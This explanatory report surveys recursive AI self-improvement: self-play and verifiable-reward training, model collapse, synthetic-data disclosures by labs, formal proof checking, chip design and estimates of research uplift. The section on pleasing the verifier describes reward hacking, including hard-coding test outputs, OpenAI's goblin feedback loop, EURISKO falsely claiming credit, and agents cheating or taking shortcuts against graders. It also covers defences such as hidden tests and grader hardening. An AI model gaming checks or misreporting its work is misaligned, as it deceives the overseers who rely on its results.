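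Labs now mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. An attempt typically gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely, so the model also learns from failures, which STaR discarded.

People still have to find the problems, and a model that keeps improving uses them up. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model both set and solve the problems. In each task, the model has to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the code to check whether the task is valid and the answer is right.

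The model also earns a reward for setting useful tasks. If it solves a task on every try or on none, the reward for having set it is zero. Otherwise the reward is:

1 − (share of tries that succeed)

The model earns 0.875 for setting a problem it solves once in eight tries, but only 0.125 for one it solves seven times in eight. This pushes it to set problems it can only just solve, and the problems get harder as it improves.

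Versions of a coding model with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points from this training. Two of the 7-billion-weight models also improved at mathematics, by 10.9 and 15.2 points on average, although they were trained only on code. Models that other groups had trained on coding problems chosen by people gained just 0.65 points in mathematics. The larger gains in larger models are encouraging, but even the largest model was tiny by frontier-lab standards.

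The "zero" in the name applies only to the practice stage, because these models, unlike AlphaZero, had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code. Zhao and colleagues also found that one version, based on Meta's Llama, occasionally produced worrying chains of reasoning, and they called for work on safer training.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model write its own training data. Their system, SEAL, shows the model a passage, and the model writes a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from the passage. A short training run on the self-edit changes the model's weights. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. SEAL uses the self-edits that lead to the best answers to train the model to write better self-edits.

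This raised the model's accuracy on the questions from 33.5 to 47.0 percent, and its notes worked better than those written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, a model with a billion weights chose how to vary a few example puzzles and how to train on them. After reinforcement learning, 72.5 percent of its choices (29 out of 40) led to a right answer, compared with 20 percent before, though settings designed by people still did better. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

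*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system. But both SEAL and this follow-up let the model choose only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure carries out the update. The approach would also take a lot of compute for a large model. SEAL tried 15 self-edits for each practice puzzle, and had to train and test a separate update for each one.

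For tasks such as writing, no program can check the answer, so labs can use AI feedback, in which a model, rather than a person, rates the answers. The rater may be a separate model or the one being trained. This can work because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. But Zweiger and colleagues argue that such methods are "fundamentally limited by the model's current evaluation abilities". According to Huxiu, Meta-Rewarding was meant to improve the model's ratings by having it evaluate them too, but the model drifted towards giving high scores.

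Some methods use a majority vote instead, treating the model's most common answer as the right one. If a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and each of two wrong answers 30 percent of the time, the vote is correct and training on it helps. If a wrong answer is the most common, training makes the mistake more frequent.

### Does training on AI output ruin a model?

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models get worse when each generation trains on the output of the one before. They called this model collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes the last model in such a chain as producing "homogeneous and often meaningless outputs".

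Rare facts disappear first. If one sentence in 1,000 in the original data mentions a certain rare disease, and a model writes 1,000 sentences, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions it. In that case, a successor trained only on those sentences learns nothing about the disease and can't write about it, so the next generation won't learn about it either. Other rare facts vanish in later rounds, and the common ones take up a growing share of the data.

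A larger sample only delays this damage. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, for data that follow a simple bell curve, completely replacing real data with synthetic data always causes some damage. At first, the minimum damage grows with the square of the number of generations. By the same formula, 100 times as much data allows only ten times as many generations before the minimum damage reaches a given level. Keeping some real data works much better, and even 1 percent makes a difference.

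The main reply to fears of collapse is that labs have no reason to throw away their human-written text, and a successor also trained on the original sentences still learns about the disease. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that models avoid collapse if synthetic data accumulates alongside real data instead of replacing it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise treats collapse as inevitable only when training excludes real data, but it also cites a proof that the share of real data must stay high enough.

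Researchers who disagree about how much real data is enough may not mean the same thing by collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a count of eight definitions, ranging from any loss of accuracy to a rapid breakdown. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as making significantly larger errors than the model would have with the same amount of natural data. A model could improve in every generation and still have collapsed by that definition. Collapse in this sense matters little to a lab that has already used most of the good human text it can find, since it can't choose natural data instead.

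Filtering is the other remedy. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which synthetic data that had passed a check was much better for training than unchecked synthetic data. In some of them, it was also better than the full set of human-written examples, because those contained mistakes that nobody had filtered out.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (July 2026) combines the two remedies. Each round generates a large bank of possible instructions, selects a small number of them, and has a strong labeller supply verified answers. It then trains a fresh copy of the original model on all the verified data collected so far, including the initial set, which people may have written. Because each round starts again from the original model, damage to one generation's weights can't pass directly to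 the next. But if the labeller is a better model than the one being trained, much of the improvement comes from the labeller, and the process is closer to teaching than to self-improvement.

Filtering also makes everything depend on the filter. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that a verifier doesn't eliminate collapse so much as "relocate" it, because after many rounds the training data converges on whatever the verifier prefers. It gives a limit on the harm:

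true reward ≥ reward according to the verifier − C√(2ε)

Here C is the largest possible reward and ε measures how far the verifier's judgements depart from the truth. If C is 1 and ε is 0.02, a model that the verifier scores at 0.9 could have a true score as low as 0.7. To halve that gap, a lab would have to cut ε to a quarter of its value. The advantage over unfiltered training is that people can estimate the verifier's errors in advance by testing it on difficult cases.

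Model collapse is a real danger when training is careless, but it isn't a good reason to expect labs to run out of useful synthetic data. Labs may have to work harder to avoid causing collapse by accident, because the web is filling up with AI-written text that is hard to tell from human writing. A lab that collects new pages will also collect the output of older models.

### New ability, or better use of the old?

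A filter can remove a model's wrong answers, but it can't add a right answer that the model never produces. This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many tries at each problem and counting it as solved if any try succeeded. With one try, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the same models before that training. With tens or hundreds of tries, the original versions overtook them. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the original version of a model with 32 billion weights solved around 9 percent more of the problems when both versions had 128 tries.

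With so many tries, a model might reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Luck explains very little of the result, because the starting model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25.

Training on verified answers can narrow the range of approaches a model uses, even if the verifier never makes a mistake. Suppose a model solves most problems with one standard approach but tries an unusual one once in a hundred attempts. The standard approach earns most of the rewards, so training makes it more common and the unusual one rarer, much as model collapse removes rare cases first. The trained model may then never solve a problem that needs the unusual approach.

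If this were a general law, the training loop could not run for long. It would stop once the model could reliably do everything it used to do occasionally, and a lab would then need another source of improvement.

There are good reasons to doubt that it is a general law. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can go beyond the abilities it started with if it trains on a curriculum, which normally means moving from easier problems to harder ones. A model that solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts would need about 7,000 tries for an even chance of one success, so in practice it learns nothing from that problem. If practice on easier versions raises its success rate on the hard problem to 5 percent, eight tries are enough for a one-in-three chance, and the problem becomes useful for training. In Pang and Wang's experiments,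 too, changing the mix of practice puzzles greatly improved the results on the hardest version.

Greater reliability on each step of a task can also look much like a new ability. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95 percent, it completes the task about 60 percent of the time. This would greatly help a lab that wants an agent to work for a week, even if the model was already capable of each step.

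Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that larger-scale training, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might do more. They tested open models with up to 32 billion weights on problems that a model answers in a single response. Their result is solid for such models, but it doesn't show how much a frontier lab gains from far longer training on tasks where an agent can run code, read the results and try something else.

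They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, clearly did add ability. The distilled models could solve problems that their starting versions could not solve even with many tries.

### What the labs say about teaching the next model

OpenAI has been the most open about using one model to teach the next. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, Bubeck said the company had used its o3 model to write a "synthetic curriculum" that taught GPT-5 complex topics "in a way that the raw web simply never could", according to the transcript in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*. He said the breakthrough was creating the right kind of data for teaching, not just more of it. He thought this exchange between generations of models foreshadowed a recursive loop. Mark Chen, then the company's chief research officer, told Forward Future that synthetic data was "bearing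 real fruit", especially in code.

An older model can teach a better one partly because it can spend a long time on each problem. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment quoted by Willison (2025), suggested that the main point of a model like o1 was to produce training data for its successor. When o1 reaches the right answer after many dead ends, the lab can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on a clean solution. The successor then learns to find quickly what o1 found only after a long search. AlphaZero improved in a similar way, by searching many moves ahead and then training its network to predict the move the search had chosen. Gwern was writing as an outsider, so OpenAI may not train its models in exactly this way.

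The best official evidence comes from the summaries that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish of the content they use to train general-purpose models (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data. OpenAI also used specialised internal models and models from other companies, mainly where suitable data was scarce. These models' output may include examples of reasoning, coding, following instructions and safe behaviour.

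So three earlier releases helped train Astra, which the summary says is not a modified version of any earlier model. According to *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI also told Axios that Astra was its first model trained with significant supervision from other models. Data from people was still important, including web pages, data that OpenAI obtained through partnerships, and examples of office work that it commissioned from experienced professionals.

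The summary puts the total text at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the highest band on the form. It doesn't give the share that was synthetic, the stage of training that used it, or the share of generated data that OpenAI rejected. It also doesn't show how much worse Astra would have been without synthetic data, which would be the most useful comparison for judging RSI. If each generation's data improved the next model by more than the previous generation's had, the loop would be getting stronger, but no public figures show whether this is happening.

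Other labs have published less. Google's description of Gemini 3 Pro includes "AI-generated synthetic data" in a list of sources, but the passage quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* gives no further detail. According to Maynard, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral had not filed the European form by mid-2026 and described their training data only in a paragraph or so of prose. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that the summaries for 46 models were missing and that the published ones were often vague. Companies have a commercial reason to withhold details, since a good recipe for synthetic data is worth a lot to a competitor.

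### When the model learns to please the verifier

In practice, a verifier's mistakes are worse than the fixed 5 percent in the example above, because training steers a model towards them. If a test checks a program on only five inputs, a model can pass by writing a program that stores the five expected outputs. Training rewards any attempt that happens to exploit this gap, which makes similar attempts more common. Researchers call this problem reward hacking.

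OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes an unusually clear case of a faulty reward, which led the company's models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 and rose further with later models.

The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. During training, a scorer was supposed to reward answers with a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the scorer gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problems. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

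The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, where creature words increased at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. The company described a feedback loop in which the scorer rewards a verbal habit, the model produces it more often, and some of those answers become training data that strengthens the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

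OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company had to add an instruction to the coding tool Codex to limit mentions of goblins. OpenAI did not report a test separating the effect of the reused answers from that of the original reward, so it's unclear how much of the spread came from synthetic data. But the case shows that a small scoring error can keep affecting models after the feature the scoring was meant for is gone. People noticed the goblins because they were funny and easy to count. A scorer that slightly favoured hard-to-maintain code, or confident answers over careful ones, could do more damage before anyone noticed.

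The problem is much older than language models. EURISKO, a 1981 program that looked for useful rules and improved its own, learned to claim credit for discoveries it had not made, according to Huxiu. Hidden tests reduced but did not eliminate cheating in the self-improving agent AIDE². Huxiu's article recommends putting the evaluator and the system's permissions where the system can't change them. Absolute Zero partly does this, since the model writes the problems but can't rewrite the Python interpreter.

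Even an evaluator that the model can't change may have gaps, so some designers now look for them in advance. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 AI research tasks from the data company Scale AI. Before the company accepts a task, AI agents try to break the grader instead of solving the problem, and the designers must fix any flaw the agents exploit. The final score comes from a hidden test in a clean environment, where the grader receives only the agent's submission. A model also checks the record of every trial for rule-breaking, and two researchers review each task. Even with these precautions, Yi and Gosai list "reaching for shortcuts" among the typical failures of the 13 frontier models they tested. Researchers can review 45 tasks themselves, but a lab that trains on many thousands of model-written problems would have to leave most of that review to other models.

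## Could mathematics, chip design, robotics or biology come early?

AI has made major progress in mathematics, but a new theorem rarely makes AI itself better. Better chips would help directly, but chips based on a new design take years to reach data centres in large numbers. Robotics and biology look slower still, because much of their feedback comes from physical trials.

### How proof checking trains a model

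In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, proofs are written as code. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. A Lean proof covers every case in the theorem, whereas software tests try only some of the possible inputs.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Lean in a training loop. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how its network, which has 3 billion weights, takes the current state of a proof, suggests next steps and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program then tries the promising steps in Lean, much as AlphaZero searches through chess moves.

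The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. It then learned from its own attempts. Each step takes one point off the score, so shorter proofs score higher. When a proof splits into separate parts, only the longest part counts. This scoring rewards dividing problems evenly, since two parts of six steps each score better than parts of three and nine.

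A prover needs a varied supply of statements to work on, unlike a chess program, which always starts from the same position. People had written relatively few statements in Lean, so DeepMind used a Gemini model to turn about 1 million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm because they still gave AlphaProof statements to work on, and it could learn from disproving a false one. In programming, by contrast, a wrong test can teach a model to write wrong code.

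This stage used the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof can also generate simpler or more general versions of a problem and train on those before returning to the original. With 12 hours of one chip's time per problem, it solved 43.7 percent of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry. With the extra training and 500 days of chip time per problem, 1,000 times as much, it solved 58.3 percent, an increase of about 15 percentage points.

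At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Their combined score was at the silver-medal level. AlphaProof took two to three days to solve each of its three problems.

Even a nearly perfect verifier doesn't guarantee success. Lean checks proofs equally well in number theory and in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, but with the extra training AlphaProof solved 75.7 percent of the past Olympiad problems in number theory and only 20.3 percent of those in combinatorics.

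### The results of 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He produced the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. Several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker took less than 28 minutes.

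A checker can't verify that a theorem means what mathematicians think it means. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so Alpöge could not word it to suit the proof. But the release also proves similar statements about a related family of functions, and three of those were written for the release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that in two of the three, changing a "less than" sign to "less than or equal to" would make the statement false. People still have to read the twenty or so lines that state the theorems, but the checker can confirm that the proof is valid without anyone reading the other 17 million.

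Cornelißen (2026) noted in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* that nobody had yet understood the proof two days after its release. Mathematicians want to understand it so that they can reuse its ideas, but a training loop only requires a check of whether the proof is correct.

OpenAI's results covered far more problems. On October 6 it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, which a proof checker would normally catch.

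In November OpenAI also settled a question about how few steps are needed to compute the Fourier transform, a calculation that breaks a signal into its frequencies. The usual method takes about n log n steps for n data points. OpenAI proved that, in a standard mathematical model of such calculations, about n√(log n) steps are enough and no method can do much better.

### Does a theorem make AI better?

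The Fourier transform result looks like the kind of mathematics that could speed up AI. For a million data points, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method might need less than a quarter of the steps. In practice, extra work in each step could cancel the gain. Most of the computing in language models is also matrix multiplication, not Fourier transforms. The Riemann hypothesis has no obvious use in training a model.

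A model's ability to prove theorems may be more useful to a lab than the theorems themselves. Proof assistants like Lean can also check software, and Hubert and colleagues mention a compiler that specialists verified this way. If models could write such proofs easily, labs could use them in training in place of some unreliable tests. Someone would still have to state exactly what the code should do, which is much harder for a website than for a sorting program. Training on mathematics may also improve a model's reasoning in other subjects, although the experiments on this gave mixed results.

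AI went from a silver medal in a school mathematics competition to the Riemann hypothesis in under two and a half years. This improvement was rapid, but it would be recursive only if the proofs had helped to build the better prover. That happened in a limited way within AlphaProof, which trained its network on its own proofs and could then find harder ones. But AlphaProof, like AlphaZero, could not help DeepMind's engineers design its successor.

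Claude is a general model, so the engineering that improved its coding probably also accounts for much of its progress in mathematics. If AI is speeding up that engineering, Claude's mathematical ability improves as a result, without contributing much to the speedup.

### Three routes back to AI

Researchers at the nonprofit Forethought distinguish three kinds of feedback, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or increases the number of chips the world can produce. The three kinds have very different delays.

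| Route | What improves | Delay before AI benefits | Relevant areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training code and data | Hours to months, because existing chips can run the new software | Coding, tuning and some mathematics |
| Chip technology | The work each chip can do | Usually years, for design and manufacture | Chip design |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Longest, because it requires new factories and equipment | Robotics |

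Biology is missing from the table because it contributes little to any of the three routes. Researchers disagree about whether the software route could keep accelerating by itself. If it couldn't, the delays in the other two would matter much more.

### Chip design

Engineers describe a chip's logic in code, test it in simulation and arrange the circuits on the chip's surface. They then send the finished design to a factory, a step called tape-out. AI can practise on much of this work because software can estimate a design's speed, power use and size before anyone makes it.

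Chip layout was an early success. At Google, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini created AlphaChip, which helps arrange the main blocks of a chip. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, AlphaChip was used on four generations of Google's AI chips and cut layout time from months to hours. But layout is only one step, and Sequoia, an investor in the pair's new company, puts the whole design process for leading-edge chips at 18 to 36 months in *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*.

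It also puts the average cost of designing a 3-nanometre chip, among the most advanced kinds, at $600 million to $650 million. Labour makes up 50 to 70 percent of that. Even if AI did all the labour for free, the remaining costs would be $180 million to $325 million.

The new company, Ricursive Intelligence, wants AI to design better chips that can then run better AI. "The idea of a recursive self-improvement loop is what inspires us," Goldie said in The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI* (2026), which reported that the company had raised $335 million. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a general-purpose version of the model behind Ricursive's chip design platform. Ricursive developed the model from scratch for $32 million, including the research, and built it to run efficiently on Nvidia's existing chips. The announcement gives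 strong results for coding but none for chip design, so it doesn't show that the model has improved any hardware.

Other start-ups have handed more of the design to AI. Architect Labs said in August 2026 that its AI had designed and verified an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification written by two people. The design was running on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture, and had not yet been manufactured as a chip of its own.

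Downing (2026) describes Frostbite, another design that had also not been manufactured, in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. In tests, it delivered 4.59 times as much performance per watt as a simple processor core. The advantage fell to 3.83 times on the 15 workloads without AI tuning, so part of the overall gain came from tuning to particular tasks.

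### How long a better chip takes to arrive

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows that this route can be slow even when the design goes quickly. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom to run finished models. OpenAI (2026) said when it announced the chip in June that its existing models were "helping improve the infrastructure used to run future models".

OpenAI wrote in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that AI helped the team explore designs, shorten rounds of testing and improve the arithmetic circuits. According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), AI made one set of circuits 8 percent smaller and the matrix engine, which multiplies matrices, 10 percent smaller. If the matrix engine took up half the chip, shrinking it by 10 percent would free 5 percent of the chip's space. This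 is valuable, but it can explain only a small part of why Jalapeño reportedly does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems OpenAI compared it with.

OpenAI says the team went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to November 2025. OpenAI plans to start using the chip by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the production in late 2027.

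By that timetable, design took about 16 of the 40 months between the start of the project and large-scale production. If AI had designed the chip instantly, the other 24 months or so would have remained, and the whole process would have been only about 1.7 times as fast. The models that helped with the design will also be at least two years old by the time most of the chips arrive.

Improvements to the code that runs on a chip arrive much sooner. OpenAI used its Astra model to get three models that were not in the original plan running well on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of one of these models, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the experts' versions. This feedback works through software, although it depends on having the new chip.

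Jalapeño isn't designed to train new models, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). But a chip that runs models cheaply could speed up AI development, because reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of attempts, and research agents also need chips to run on.

Two other problems make chip design harder to practise than programming. Simulators are imperfect, and even though OpenAI's simulator predicts performance to within 5 percent of the real hardware, that is accurate enough to reject a bad idea but perhaps not to choose between designs that differ by 2 percent. Good examples are also scarce because, according to Huxiu, most real designs stay inside chip companies. Start-ups that make their own chips may find it especially hard to get this data from companies that see them as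 competitors.

Even an excellent chip design needs parts and a factory. In January 2026 Hassabis said shortages of components such as high-bandwidth memory were limiting how fast AI could scale, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. A better design can get more work out of scarce memory and electricity, but it can't increase the supply, which would require progress in chip production.

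### Robotics

Anthropic says robotics "might quickly follow" recursive self-improvement and become cheaper and more capable in a similar way. On this view, AI would first become much better at building AI, and the resulting systems would then make rapid progress in robotics. They could write better control software, build more realistic simulators and learn more from each physical trial.

They would still need some physical trials. If a task takes a robot two minutes, including the time to put everything back, one robot can make 720 attempts a day. It would need about 85 days to make 61,000 attempts, the number of answers that the small language model in an earlier example produced in three hours. A thousand robots could make them in about two hours, so for short tasks the obstacle is mostly the cost of the robots. More robots help much less with testing whether a joint will last five years.

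Robots would contribute to AI mainly by helping to build and run chip factories, power stations and data centres. This could eventually matter a great deal if shortages of chips and electricity hold AI back. But companies would first have to manufacture the robots, and the factories would still take years to build. Robotics is therefore more likely to extend an acceleration that began in software than to start one.

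### Biology

Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial on September 9, 2026. Phase 3 is usually the last and largest stage of testing before approval. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. A better model might have found the drug sooner, but it couldn't make the drug's effects on patients' lungs appear any faster.

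New drugs would also have to get through the same trials and regulators, however many AI found. Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that today's institutions have "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates. If AI found ten times as many candidates and the number of trials stayed the same, most candidates would have to wait. Anthropic thinks more powerful AI could make trials more productive, and governments could make room for more trials, but both would take time.

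A new cancer drug would also do little to improve AI. In the same interview, Clark described biology, medicine and robotics as fields that companies could steer self-improving AI towards, not as ways to create it.

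## How much has AI sped up AI development so far?

The best outside estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had been before late 2025, mostly because of AI. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic has kept most of the evidence secret. Some of the larger numbers people cite, such as an eightfold rise in code, do not measure progress.

### Code, uplift and acceleration

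Suppose an engineer at a lab starts producing eight times as much code. Some of it may be wordier or do jobs that barely matter, and the engineer still has to plan experiments, talk to colleagues and interpret results, so the engineer's useful output might only triple. Even if everyone at the lab produced three times as much, its models wouldn't improve three times as fast, because progress also depends on how much compute the lab has for experiments and training.

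Uplift is how much more a person produces with AI than without it. An uplift of 3 usually means that AI is as useful as making every researcher think and work three times as fast. Tripling the number of researchers would help less, since they would have to coordinate. Acceleration is how much faster the models' capabilities improve than they used to.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's eightfold figure is the code merged per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 divided by the average for 2021 to 2024. The ratio was 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold rise would mean for research if each line of code were as useful as before.

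His simplest model treats research output Y as a combination of code C and everything else a researcher does, N:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor M and the other work stays the same, the uplift U is:

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. It is much smaller than 8 because extra code helps less and less when the rest of the work doesn't keep up.

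Kwa chose a β of one half because it was roughly the middle of the answers people gave him, and he is quite unsure of it. The result depends heavily on this choice. The same formula gives an uplift of 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70 percent.

The formula also assumes that code can replace other work only to a moderate degree. For example, a researcher might write a program to run 20 variations of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa therefore tried a more general model, in which σ measures how easily code can replace other work and g is how much faster AI makes each hour of coding:

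U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)), where M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

He then worked out which values of g and U would fit an eightfold rise in code:

| How easily code replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

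The uplift hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will move their time away from coding, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, researchers will spend most of their time on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce that much code. The two effects happen to cancel almost exactly when code output has risen about 7.4 times, so the uplift would vary more if the rise were very different.

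The model also rules out a simple bottleneck in which every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. With such a bottleneck, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most have doubled the amount of code they produced.

AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa allowed for this, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

A more serious objection is that AI may write more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers' finished changes were somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. At a middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's real increase in code would be about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's model would give an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa replies that AI was already writing most of the code when the ratio was 2.5, and that newer models aren't much wordier, so the rise from 2.5 to 8 must be mostly real. This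 is a good reply, but it leaves the earlier rise to 2.5 in doubt. If that earlier rise were all padding, the remaining 3.2-fold rise would imply an uplift of 1.8 with β at one half.

Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks connect. One of them, Nate Rush, objected that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as hand-written code and much of it has little value, the real increase could be nearer 2.5 times. The simple formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6.

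Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He assumes that AI helps only with code, which makes the estimate too low. The objections are reasons to lower it, and nobody outside Anthropic has the data to say by how much.

### Can people tell how much faster they are?

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. In a March 2026 survey, their median answer was that AI made them 4 times as productive, according to Kwa. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the true figure was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He had low confidence in this, but he thought that well-informed Anthropic employees believed the figure was closer to 1.5 than to 4.

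There are good reasons to distrust such surveys. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and cited its own research showing that people answer such questions badly.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on a randomly chosen portion of their tasks. They believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tasks actually took them about 20 percent longer with it. Part of the reason was that they had little experience with the tools, which isn't true of Anthropic's staff in 2026. But the trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them.

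METR repeated the trial with newer models and found signs of a real speed-up, but it no longer trusts the method (*Progress Report*, 2026). Some developers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they didn't want to do that work without AI. AI would have helped these people and tasks most, so METR (2026) thinks its estimate of the speed-up is probably too low. Pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to accept the rules.

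Speedup is also hard to measure when developers run several agents at once. Suppose a task takes a developer one hour by hand and takes an agent two hours, but the developer runs four agents in parallel. Timing each task would suggest that AI halves the developer's speed, even though the developer finishes two tasks an hour instead of one.

A person can also be much faster at tasks that aren't worth much. METR (2026) therefore asked separately in a later survey about speed (the difference in how long tasks take) and value (what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable). According to Kwa, participants in METR's survey reported an average uplift of around 2.

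By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting much larger speedups. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

OpenAI's figures on agent spending, which reached $23,000 in a day for some researchers, don't rely on self-reports, but they measure spending rather than research output. A researcher who sets ten agents on the same problem and keeps one answer spends ten times as much without producing ten times as much research. The $23,000 figure also comes from the heaviest users, who aren't typical.

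### METR's assessment of Anthropic

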